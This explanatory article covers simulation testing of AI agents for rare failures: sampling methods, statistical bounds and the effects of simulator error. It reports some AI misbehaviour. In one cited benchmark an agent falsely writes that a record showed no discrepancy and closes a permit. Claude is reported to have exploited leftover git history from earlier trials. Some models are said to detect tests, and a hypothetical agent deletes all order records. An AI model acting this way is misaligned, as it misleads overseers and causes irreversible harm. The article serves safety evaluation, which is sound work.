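# Testing AI agents in simulation for rare failures and long-run behaviour

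## What testing a plan in simulation involves

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a sequence of actions, usually through software tools, and reacting to the results. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a surrounding program that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the replies. Some actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file, can't be undone. The agent's operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does, therefore has good reason to observe it first where it can do no harm. In a simulation test, the agent does its job as usual, but a simulator replaces the live systems and responds to each of the agent's actions. Anything that can stand in for the real environment in this way is a simulator.

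A plan is the course of action the agent intends to follow, whether it writes out the steps beforehand or decides them one at a time. A scenario is the starting situation and any later events that the test presents. A run is one complete sequence of actions and responses, which researchers also call a rollout, trajectory or trial. A run's horizon is its length, measured in steps or time.

The method is older than language models. In the 1980s aviation engineers had to show that the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision, would work in situations that almost never occur. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* that a flight test can examine only a few situations and that radar seldom records a near-collision. In 1984 the research organisation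 MITRE therefore built a statistical model of aircraft encounters from radar data at 12 sites. Engineers draw random encounters from such a model, typically millions of them, and count how often two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Developers of automated driving adopted the same approach. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list simulated lane changes, stop signs and pedestrian crossings among the usual tests. In aviation, Stroeve (2023) found in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* that pilot performance contributed more to the remaining collision risk than encounter types or sensor errors did.

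A software agent might run an online shop's orders and refunds for ten weeks, reading incoming orders, answering customers, granting or declining refunds and keeping the order database tidy, all in about 1,000 actions. The operator most fears the irreversible deletion of the order records. This is a rare failure, a specified bad outcome so improbable per run that ordinary test suites will usually not contain an instance of it. For example, in week seven the agent could receive a warning that the disk is nearly full, decide to clear out some old test orders, and write a deletion command whose filter matches every order in the database. The only backup, stored on the same disk, would be lost too. Nothing in week one would have shown that this was going to happen. A longer job also gives the failure more chances to occur. If each action had a one-in-a-million chance of ending like this, the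 chance over the whole ten weeks would be about one in a thousand.

### One test from start to finish

The operator first draws a scenario. For the shop, the scenario fixes the products, the open orders, the refund policy and the tools the agent may call. It also schedules later events, such as the disk warning or a customer whose parcel never came. The agent sees only what it would see in the real job and responds with an action, such as looking up an order. The simulator returns a response and updates its record of the shop, so that a refund made on Monday is still on record on Thursday. This continues until the agent finishes or the run reaches its horizon.

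A person or a program then has to judge the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, separates the transcript (the full record of outputs and tool calls) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). When an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Deleted order records are easy to check, since a short program can count the orders and try to restore the missing ones. Whether the agent treated an angry customer decently is harder to put into code, so testers have a second language model or a person judge such questions.

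Transcripts are worth reading even when the outcome looks clear. Britain's AI Security Institute analyses them alongside pass rates, partly because a bug in the test can stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise solve. In a safety test, such a bug could make an agent look safer than it is, because a broken delete command would leave the records intact even if the agent tried to delete them.

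Finally, the operator resets everything, repeats the exercise with both old and new scenarios, and reports the share of runs that failed. The reset needs care. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history (the log of changes to code) left behind by earlier trials.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that includes all of these steps. The agent is an assistant in a building-permit office. A summary states that one building has passed all its inspections, but the source records show that a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. A language model plays the user and presses the agent to keep the file moving. The agent looks up the records, which show the pending reinspection, but it writes that the check found no blocking discrepancy and closes the permit on the next turn. The simulated tool logs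 a forbidden call, and a judge model labels the run unsafe.

The researchers put 12 agents through 1,072 such scenarios, once with instructions that stressed trust and once with a warning about the agent's limits. Of the 25,728 runs, 47.1% were unsafe on average. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke failure, with a simulated user whose role is to apply pressure. A real permit office would meet a different mix of cases, so its manager cannot use this figure to predict how often an agent would act unsafely there.

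Software vendors now sell the procedure as a product. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* describes two steps. First, a language model generates scenarios from the agent's instructions and tool definitions. Each scenario has an opening message and a hidden conversation plan, which sets out the simulated user's goals and reactions. Then the simulated user talks to the agent while the platform records a trace of model inputs, responses and tool calls. By default, a session stops after five turns. That is long enough to simulate a customer who books a flight and changes his mind, but far too short to simulate week seven in the shop.

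### When the agent does the simulating

In all these cases the operator runs the test before deployment to learn about the agent. An agent can also use a simulator during a task to test its plan. The shop agent, for example, could run its deletion command on a copy of the database and count the orders that remain. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulators that return text, describes two ways an agent can do this. It can propose several actions, simulate the consequences of each and take the best one. Or it can choose one action, simulate it, and then either carry it out or revise it depending on the result.

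The two practices can share a simulator and are easy to confuse. An operator's test covers the range of situations the agent may meet, and helps the operator decide whether to deploy the agent and with which permissions. The agent's own check concerns the situation at hand, often looks only a few steps ahead, and has to finish quickly because the customer is waiting. During this check, some systems use the same language model that proposed the action to predict its result, so a model that misjudges the deletion command when writing it may well misjudge it again when predicting its effect.

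### Five kinds of simulator

Simulators differ in what produces the response, and so in what the operator has to supply.

An executable copy is the real software, or a program that imitates it, running apart from the live system on invented data. WebArena, which tests agents on browser tasks, and OSWorld, which gives them a whole operating system, work like this. The operator needs the software, believable data, a quick way to reset both, and stand-ins for outside services such as a bank. A deletion command then actually deletes data in the copy. Li and colleagues also recommend using code as the simulator when an environment's rules are fixed and can be written in code, because anyone can replay and verify what the simulator did. The drawback is that somebody has to build each environment separately.

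In an emulated tool, a language model takes the place of this software. It reads the tool's description and the agent's request and writes a plausible reply. ToolEmu, which Jia and colleagues cite as a forerunner, uses this kind of sandbox to look for risky behaviour. Emulation is attractive for tools that are laborious to copy, because the operator needs little more than the tool descriptions and a good prompt. But the model has to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Otherwise, order records that the agent deleted on Tuesday may reappear on Wednesday, erasing the event the test was meant to detect.

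A simulated user is a language model that plays the person the agent is serving. It needs a goal and some instructions for how to react, both hidden from the agent. Some researchers train a model specifically for this role. Li and colleagues report one trained on 384,000 real conversations between people and AI assistants.

An operator with a system already in use can replay recorded interactions by giving the new agent the beginning of a real exchange and letting it continue. The great advantage of this method is that the situations are real, but the operator needs the logs and the right to use them. If the new agent does something the old one did not, the log has no reply to it. In deployment simulation, the method of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a second language model writes the missing tool responses.

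The last kind is the world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. In symbols, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ the model's prediction. *False Prophets* (2026), a study of the security of world models, describes the use that matters most for software agents, in which the agent issues a command and the world model predicts what the terminal would print, without executing anything. Training a world model takes recorded runs, often a great many. Li and colleagues report that accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 runs in closed text environments but was still rising at 70,000 in a simulated web shop. They also count a language model that has been prompted but not specially trained as a world model, so the distinction between world models and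 emulated tools is not sharp.

An operator can combine these, for example by testing the shop agent with a copied database, an emulated courier service and simulated customers. Every part affects the test's fidelity, which is how closely the simulator's responses and the agent's behaviour match those in the real setting. The agent's behaviour can differ even when the simulator's responses are perfect, because some models detect that they are being tested.

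### The failure probability

What the operator of the shop would most like to have is a single number, the probability $p$ that a run of ten weeks ends with the order records gone:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\big[F(s, a, e)\big]$$

Here $F$ equals 1 if the run contains the failure and 0 otherwise, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The outermost average is over scenarios $s$, drawn from $D$, the mix of situations the agent will meet in deployment. The next is over $a$, the agent's own randomness, because a language model usually samples its words and so can act differently in the same situation. The innermost is over $e$, chance in the environment, such as when a customer writes or whether the payment server times out. Corso and colleagues write the failure probability more compactly, as one average over "disturbances" from the environment, and treat the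 system under test as fixed, which suits an autopilot better than a language model.

The averages are worth keeping separate because quite different agents can have the same $p$. Suppose two shop agents both fail once in a thousand runs. One deletes the records whenever the disk warning has a certain wording, which occurs in one shop in a thousand. The other has the same small chance of failing in any shop. An operator who repeats an ordinary scenario will never see the first agent fail, but a single run of the right scenario will reveal the fault. The chance of seeing the second agent fail depends only on the number of runs, whichever scenarios are used.

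### Whether it can fail and how often it will

One run in which the agent deletes the records shows that it can do so, at least in the simulator, even if the tester tried thousands of wordings of the disk warning and kept the one that worked. Engineers call such a search falsification. Corso and colleagues distinguish it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability that any failure occurs, and they link the last of these to acceptance and certification. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) likewise treats the probability as the more comprehensive measure of safety. However, all nine tools that Corso and colleagues compared search for failures, and only one also estimates how probable they are.

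A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. When the tester can observe only a system's inputs and outputs, as is normal with a large neural network, proving that no failure exists may take an impractically large or even infinite number of samples.

Testers who measure success instead of failure also have to choose which question to answer. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Pass@k may be the right measure for a programmer who can throw away the bad attempts, but pass^k is probably more useful to the shop's operator, who can't undo a bad week.

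Estimating how often the agent will fail requires knowledge of $D$, which falsification does not. If half of a test suite consists of disk warnings with fatal wording, half of the first agent's runs will end in deletion, even though its true rate is one in a thousand. To calculate the true rate from the test results, the operator has to know how common each scenario is in real shops.

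## Theory: how many runs a rare failure needs, and what simulator error does to the answer

Suppose for now that the operator knows how common each scenario is and that the simulator is perfect. Every run is then an independent draw from the mix of situations the agent will meet in deployment, and the operator can estimate the failure probability $p$ by counting failures. This works well for common failures but takes many runs for rare ones. A vendor who expects 100,000 shops to install the agent may want $p$ no higher than one in 100,000, so that on average at most one shop loses its orders over the ten weeks.

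### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, a tester who has seen $n$ clean runs rules out every value of $p$ that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is one in 1,000. To lower it to one in 100,000, the vendor needs about 300,000 clean runs, or 300 million simulated actions at 1,000 actions a run. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one run fails, the 95% bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the vendor needs about 470,000 runs to lower it to one in 100,000.

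An agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the bound has a 5% chance of completing the test with no failures. A vendor who tests twenty such versions should therefore expect one to pass. If the vendor releases that version, its clean result is very weak evidence that its failure rate is below the bound.

The runs also have to be independent draws from the real mix of scenarios. The shop agent deletes the records only when the disk warning has a certain wording, which happens in one shop in a thousand. A tester who writes 300 scenarios and repeats each 1,000 times has 300,000 runs, but only 300 chances to include that wording. With probability $0.999^{300}$, about 74%, none of the scenarios contains it and every run is clean. Applying the rule of three to all 300,000 runs then wrongly gives an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure rate, which is actually one in 1,000.

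### Estimating the rate by plain sampling

A bound may be enough to approve a release, but it can't tell the operator whether a new version is twice as dangerous as the old one. For that the operator needs an estimate, and the obvious one is the share of $N$ runs that failed. Researchers call this plain, crude or naive Monte Carlo. Each run contributes a 1 or a 0, so the estimate has variance $p(1-p)/N$. What matters for a tiny $p$ is the error relative to $p$ itself, and the relative standard error is

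$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

Setting this to 10% gives $N \approx 100/p$. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, that is about 10 million runs, more than thirty times what the clean-run bound required. The tester needs to observe about 100 failures, however rare they are. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, use the same formula to explain why plain sampling is so inefficient for rare events.

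Road tests have the same difficulty. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) puts the accident rate of human drivers at around 1.5 per 100 million miles. A self-driving car with that rate would have to cover nearly 7 billion miles to produce 100 accidents.

### Importance sampling

The tester can do better by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for having done so. Write $P(x)$ for the probability of run $x$ in deployment, and $Q(x)$ for its probability under the proposal, the distribution from which the tester actually draws. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ changes nothing:

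$$p = \sum_x P(x)F(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,F(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over runs from $Q$ in which each failure counts with weight $w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$. The importance sampling estimator is therefore

$$\hat p_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)F(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim Q,$$

and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_{\text{IS}}) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q\big[w^2F\big] - p^2\Big).$$

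If half of the shop scenarios carry the fatal disk warning instead of one in a thousand, each deletion counts with weight $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and the weighted average estimates the true rate. The estimate is right on average as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every failing run that could really happen.

How many runs this saves depends on the weights. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) describes the best possible proposal, which draws only failing runs, in their natural proportions. Every weight then equals $p$, the variance is zero, and one run gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing $p$, but a good proposal approximates it.

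A slightly less perfect case gives a realistic idea of the gain. Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000, the proposal raises it to 10%, and all failing runs have the same weight, which must be $10^{-5}/0.1 = 10^{-4}$. Then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_{\text{IS}})}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{0.1 \times 10^{-8}}{10^{-10}} - 1\right) = \frac{9}{N},$$

and a relative standard error of 10% takes 900 runs instead of 10 million.

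Equal weights are hard to achieve. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce an estimate with infinite variance. This problem usually arises when a system can fail in several ways and the proposal distribution favours only one. Other kinds of failure then seldom appear in the test, but they carry very large weights when they do.

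The problem is worse if the neglected kind of failure never turns up, because then nothing looks wrong. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a bell-shaped random variable with two failure regions, one in each tail. Suppose the variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and values above 4 or below −3 count as failures. The true failure probability is about 1.4 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the lower tail. A tester who knows only about the upper tail shifts the proposal's mean to 4. With 10,000 draws, the estimate comes out near 3 in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 44, yet its apparent standard error is only about 2%. The chance that a single draw lands below −3 is roughly one in 800 billion, so the tester will not see the mistake in the data.

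A tester who knows every failure region can use a mixture of proposals, one for each region. For systems too complicated for that, Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on $p$ instead. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around the whole failure region, perhaps including some safe cases, and then estimate the probability of everything inside it. Their guarantee that the boundary misses no failure assumes that if some conditions cause a crash, conditions that are worse in every respect do too. That assumption makes sense for closing speed and braking distance, which can be ordered by severity, but not for the possible wordings of a disk warning.

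### Why long runs break the weights

With a language model the tester can in principle calculate the weights exactly. The model generates text token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each. The probability of the whole text is the product, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. If the tester changes the agent's choices but leaves the environment alone, the environment's probabilities cancel, and the weight of a run with $T$ steps is

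$$w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(a_t \mid h_t)}{Q(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $h_t$ everything that happened before it.

Long products of this kind are unstable. Suppose the tester makes the actions that lead towards deletion 1% more likely at each step. A run that takes a favoured action at all 1,000 steps is then $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$ times as common in the test as in deployment, so it has a weight of 1/21,000. A run that reaches the same deletion by a route the tester did not favour, with a weight of about 1, counts as much as 21,000 runs of the first kind. The estimate will probably be too low until such a run turns up, and will then jump.

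Few runs follow a tilt at every step, so the typical damage is smaller than this. Suppose each step is a choice between two equally likely actions, and the tester changes their probabilities to $(1+\delta)/2$ and $(1-\delta)/2$. If the choices are unrelated to the failure, the tester needs about $(1-\delta^2)^{-T}$ times as many runs as with plain sampling. Over 1,000 steps, that is only 1.1 times as many for a tilt of 1%, but 12 times as many for 5% and 23,000 times as many for 10%. The 1% tilt adds few runs, but it is too weak to raise the probability of a one-in-100,000 failure to anywhere near 10%. An agent's action is usually many tokens long, so a real run has far more than 1,000 factors to multiply.

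One remedy is to tilt the probabilities of only a few things, such as the choice of scenario or the wording of one warning, and let the agent act normally from there. The weight then has only a few factors, however long the run is. This helps if the agent reacts to a particular wording, but not at all if it has the same small chance of failing in any shop.

Dorman and colleagues take another way, which they try out on a small story-writing model. They give each complete text a score $\phi(x)$ and aim for the distribution

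$$P_\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}P(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the weight, $P(x)$ cancels and leaves $Z(\lambda)e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$, which depends on one number per text instead of a long product. The cost moves to the sampling. Nobody can draw from $P_\lambda$ directly, so the method starts with an ordinary text, cuts it at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that leads to the right distribution in the end. Successive texts resemble each other, and the tester has to estimate $Z(\lambda)$ as well. For an agent, cutting a run in the middle would also require a simulator that can return to exactly the state it was in at that point.

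### Splitting

Splitting needs no weights. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events, each of which contains the next. If $F_1 \supset F_2 \supset \dots \supset F_m$ are these events and $F_m$ is the failure, then

$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

One in a million is the product of six factors of one in ten, and a tester can estimate a probability of one in ten quite well from a thousand runs. Here is the procedure when the failure is a near-collision between two simulated aircraft.

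1. Simulate 1,000 encounters and note how close the aircraft came in each. Find the distance that the closest 100 got within. Coming within this distance is the event $F_1$, and its estimated probability is one in ten.
2. Take those 100 encounters back to the moment when they first crossed the threshold. Continue each from there ten times with fresh randomness, which gives 1,000 encounters that all belong to $F_1$.
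3. Find the distance that the closest 100 of these got within. This defines $F_2$, again with a conditional probability of one in ten.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the near-collision itself, and multiply the fractions. For a one-in-a-million event this happens at about the sixth level.

The procedure takes about 6,000 runs in total. If the runs within each level were independent, each level would add $0.9/(0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.009$ to the relative variance, and the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 23%. Reducing that to 10% would take 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs for the same error.

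In practice the true error is larger, because ten continuations of one encounter share its past and so are not independent. Subset simulation, the version that structural engineers use, also produces dependent samples, according to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025). The method treats all the random inputs of a run as one long list, makes small random changes to the list, and keeps a change only if the run still lies beyond the current threshold. Drawing fresh runs and discarding those that fall short of the threshold would avoid this dependence, but *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes that as too computationally demanding at the higher levels. At the sixth level, only one fresh run in 100,000 would qualify. Keeping one run in ten is a compromise, because a smaller fraction makes reaching each level a rare event in itself and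 a larger one requires too many levels. Testers usually fix the fraction between 0.1 and 0.3, according to *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026).

All of this depends on a measure of how close a run has come to failing. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) defines the levels by a performance function, such as the peak response of a structure during an earthquake, and failure means exceeding a critical value. For aircraft, the measure is distance. It is much less clear what to measure for the shop agent, because all the orders can be intact until a single command deletes them.

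The operator could use milestones instead: the disk warning arrives, the agent decides to free up space, it decides to delete orders, and it writes a filter that is too broad. Or the score could be the probability that the model assigns to the fatal command at each step, even in runs where it writes something else. A tester can also extrapolate from the most extreme of these scores. But if the measure is poor, splitting discards the wrong runs. For example, an agent that deletes the records by mistake during a routine price update never passes the disk-warning milestone. Splitting would miss this route, just as a badly chosen proposal would.

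### From one step to a whole run

Testers would save a great deal of work if they could measure the failure rate per step in short runs and calculate the rate for long ones. If each step fails with probability $q$ and the steps are independent, the agent survives all $T$ steps with probability $(1-q)^T$, so

$$p = 1-(1-q)^T.$$

When $Tq$ is small, the probability that a run fails is almost exactly $Tq$. To meet the vendor's target of one in 100,000 over 1,000 steps, $q$ has to be below one in 100 million. As $Tq$ gets larger, the probability rises more slowly than $Tq$. At $q = 1/1000$, where $Tq = 1$, the run fails with probability 63%.

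The product $Tq$ is an upper limit on $p$ even if the steps are not independent, but only if $q$ is at least the true failure probability at each step of a long run. Short runs may not reveal that probability, because some mistakes do no harm until later. For example, the shop agent might write in its notes in week one that any order without a customer name is a test order. That note would do no harm until the agent next cleared up the database.

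Suppose the agent has a one-in-100,000 chance at each step of writing such a note, and that once the note exists, each later step has a 1% chance of ending in deletion. In a ten-step test, few steps remain after the note is written, and the failure probability is about 4.4 in a million. In a 1,000-step run, the agent writes the note nearly 1% of the time, and most of these runs have enough steps left for the deletion to follow, so the failure rate is about 9 in 1,000. A tester who assumes that steps fail independently would multiply the ten-step figure by 100 and predict about 4.4 failures in 10,000 runs, which is about a twentieth of the true rate.

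Dependence can also make long runs safer than the short ones suggest. For example, an agent that checks its notes against the database every week will catch some of its mistakes. The formula doesn't account for dependence in either direction, so the operator has to simulate some runs at full length.

### The bound on simulator error

So far we have assumed a perfect simulator. Now suppose it is slightly wrong at every step. Let $e$ be the largest difference, over all states, actions and possible next events, between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real system. (For a given state and action, the largest difference is called the total variation distance between the two distributions.) For example, if the simulator reports a payment failure 2% of the time and the real server does so 3% of the time, $e$ is at least 0.01.

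Let $D_t$ be the same kind of difference after $t$ steps, between the simulated run as a whole and the real one. It has two sources. The simulator makes a fresh error at step $t$, which is at most $e$. And the two runs may already have differed before that step, by $D_{t-1}$, which one more step can carry forward but not enlarge. Hence

$$D_t \le e + D_{t-1}, \qquad D_0 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_T \le Te.$$

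The probability of any event in the run, including the rare failure, therefore differs between the simulator and reality by at most $Te$:

$$|p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}| \le \min(1,\,Te).$$

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this version for agents that predict how a program would run instead of running it. The result derives from the simulation lemma in reinforcement learning. The paper also adds a term for the evaluator that scores the final state. This term enters once per run rather than once per step, but it can still be too large when failures are rare. If a judge model wrongly flags one safe run in 10,000, those false flags alone amount to ten times as many failures as the vendor's target allows.

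To guarantee an accuracy of one in a million over 1,000 steps, $e$ must be below one in a billion, which is infeasible to confirm in practice. Even if the operator could recognise each wrong response on sight, the rule of three would require 3 billion real steps without a wrong response, or 3 million real ten-week runs. If the agent itself carried out those runs and none ended in deletion, they would show that $p$ is below one in a million without any need for the simulator.

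*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives an example in which a simulator is practically as wrong as the simple bound allows. The real system always stays in a good state, but the simulator enters a bad state with probability $e$ at each step and never leaves it. After $T$ steps, the real probability of being in the bad state is zero, while the simulator's is $1-(1-e)^T$. When $Te$ is small, this is practically $Te$, so no general argument can improve much on the simple bound for rare failures. The bound overstates the error as $Te$ approaches 1, because it keeps adding new disagreement after most of the possible disagreement has occurred. With $Te = 1$ over 1,000 steps, the bound is 100%, but the true worst case is 63%. Citing this result, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that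 better guarantees must come from how the simulator learns.

Simulator error affects quantities that add up over a run more than it affects single events. If the operator wants to know the total refunded in ten weeks, an early error can distort every later step, and the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some researchers run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time. Such short runs may be acceptable for an agent that checks its next few actions in a world model, but the shop's operator needs all 1,000 steps.

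### When the bound is too pessimistic

Most simulators violate the one-in-a-billion condition by a wide margin. A language model that emulates a courier service will hardly ever reproduce the real service's reply word for word, so $e$ is close to 1 and the bound allows any answer. Yet the agent may delete the records equally often in both settings, because the courier's phrasing has nothing to do with the disk. Total variation counts every difference, including those that don't affect the failure. Errors can also cancel out, and some disappear when the agent rereads the database and continues from a correct state.

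The bound is also pessimistic because it uses the error at the worst state anywhere, even if that state is on a settings page that the agent never opens. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the simulation lemma with the error averaged over the states that the agent visits in the model, so errors on such a page don't count. But an average can hide the errors that matter for rare failures. If a simulator is completely wrong at one step that occurs in one run in 100,000, and flawless everywhere else, its average error per step is about one in 100 million. If that step is the deletion command, the simulator can still get the entire failure rate wrong.

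Choosing between agents requires less simulator accuracy than estimating their absolute failure rates. Lee and colleagues show that the option with the best simulated score is the best option if the true gap between the top two is more than twice the largest error in the scores. An operator choosing between an agent that fails in 5% of runs and one that fails in 1% can therefore tolerate errors of just under two percentage points. But if both rates are around one in 100,000, the gap is tiny, so the permitted error is too.

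The guarantee is much better if we assume that every transition probability in the simulator is correct to within 0.01% of its own value, so that the allowed error is smaller for rarer events. The probability of a 1,000-step run is a product of 1,000 such numbers, so it is correct to within a factor of $1.0001^{1000} \approx 1.105$. The same holds for the sum over all failing runs, so the simulated failure rate is at most about 10% off, however small it is. This is the same calculation that showed why importance weights are unstable, because an inaccurate simulator is in effect a proposal distribution whose weights are unknown. The assumption fails if the simulator gives probability zero to something that really happens.

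### Scenarios that the simulator lacks

Suppose the shop simulator represents 999 out of 1,000 real situations faithfully, and in these the agent deletes the records once in a million runs. The remaining one in 1,000 are shops whose owner has mixed test orders with real ones in a way that the designers of the simulator never thought of. There the agent deletes the records in 1% of runs. With $m$ for the share of missing situations, the real failure rate is

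$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-m)\,p_{\text{in}} + m\,p_{\text{out}} = 0.999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

This is eleven times the rate in the simulator, and more than 90% of it comes from situations that the simulator can't produce. An operator who does 100 million simulated runs will see about 100 failures and report a rate between 0.8 and 1.2 in a million with 95% confidence. With 10 billion runs, the interval narrows to between 0.98 and 1.02 in a million. The true rate, 11 in a million, is outside both intervals. Importance sampling and splitting would reach the same wrong number sooner, because both estimate the simulator's failure rate.

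The designers can't easily avoid such gaps by building the simulator from recorded data. Sarkar and Czarnecki note that driving data often leave out rare behaviour. Their model of human drivers can generate unusual manoeuvres, but only those its assumptions allow.

The operator can use real data to put an upper bound on $m$. If every situation missing from the simulator might end in deletion, $p_{\text{real}}$ can be as high as $p_{\text{in}} + m$, so keeping it below one in 100,000 requires $m$ to be below about 9 in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 330,000 real shop histories without one situation that the simulator can't represent. If the operator has good reason to believe that the agent fails in at most 1% of unfamiliar situations, about 3,300 such histories are enough.

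These histories can come from shops that people run, so collecting them puts no orders at risk. But they won't contain situations that only an agent would create, such as a database full of orders that the agent relabelled as tests in week two.

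## Experiments on estimating how often rare failures occur

Researchers can judge an estimator of rare failures only if they know the true failure rate independently. They usually find it by brute force, choosing a failure that is rare but common enough to observe and running the simulator millions of times. They then check how close the estimator comes to that rate with a small fraction of the runs. Engineers did this with simulated vehicles and robots before anyone tried it on language models.

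### Cars, rockets and a pendulum

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that, like splitting, moves from ordinary runs to failures in stages. It makes each run less likely by a factor of $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is how far the run stayed from failing, whereas splitting discards every run that misses a threshold. Raising $\beta$ in steps shifts the runs towards failure, and multiplying the ratios between successive stages gives the failure probability. The method also uses the gradient of the safety score, which shows how a small change in the wind or the track would make the run worse. A neural network reshapes the distribution of runs at each stage so that neighbouring stages overlap.

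The researchers tested it on three simulators. MountainCar is a toy problem in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill. In the second, a rocket lands on a pad in gusty wind described by 100 numbers. The third, CarRacing, is a driving game whose track depends on 24 numbers. Every method was allowed the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000. The researchers estimated the true failure rates from 50 million plain runs, or 2 million for CarRacing, where a single run could take a minute. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error over ten trials as a share of the true rate. For the two racing agents, this error includes only the scatter between trials, because even 2 million runs left the true rate uncertain.

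| Test | True failure rate | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent 1 | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent 2 | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Plain sampling would have needed about a hundred times as many landings to match neural bridge sampling on the first rocket. On MountainCar the gain was only about 2.5-fold, and splitting did worse than plain sampling because it explored the oddly shaped failure region poorly. The two racing agents had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, yet one was between two and three times as likely to fail badly. Other researchers had proved that the MountainCar controller reaches the required score from every starting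 position in a certain range, but their proof covered only cars that start at rest. With a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed 16 times in a million.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) estimated how often an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller tries to keep upright, would fall when pushed at random in each of 20 steps. This task is simpler than an agent's job, but chance affects every step in both. They extended the cross-entropy method, which automatically finds a proposal for importance sampling. The method draws some runs, keeps those that came closest to failing, adjusts the proposal to make such runs more common, and repeats. In their version, the push also depends on the pole's current position and speed.

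The researchers used 5 million plain runs to establish that the true failure rate was about 20 in a million. With 50,000 runs, plain sampling was off by about 100% on average. With one proposal, the new method was off by 51%, almost always on the low side, because the proposal learned to topple the pole in only one direction. Adaptive stress testing, which searches for likely failures, also concentrated on one direction. With two proposals, one for each direction, the new method's error dropped to 10%. The one-sided error is an example of the missing-region problem in importance sampling. The two ways a pole can fall are obvious, but few people could list every way a shop agent might delete its orders. The method also failed when each action had many dimensions, and an action written in text has a great many.

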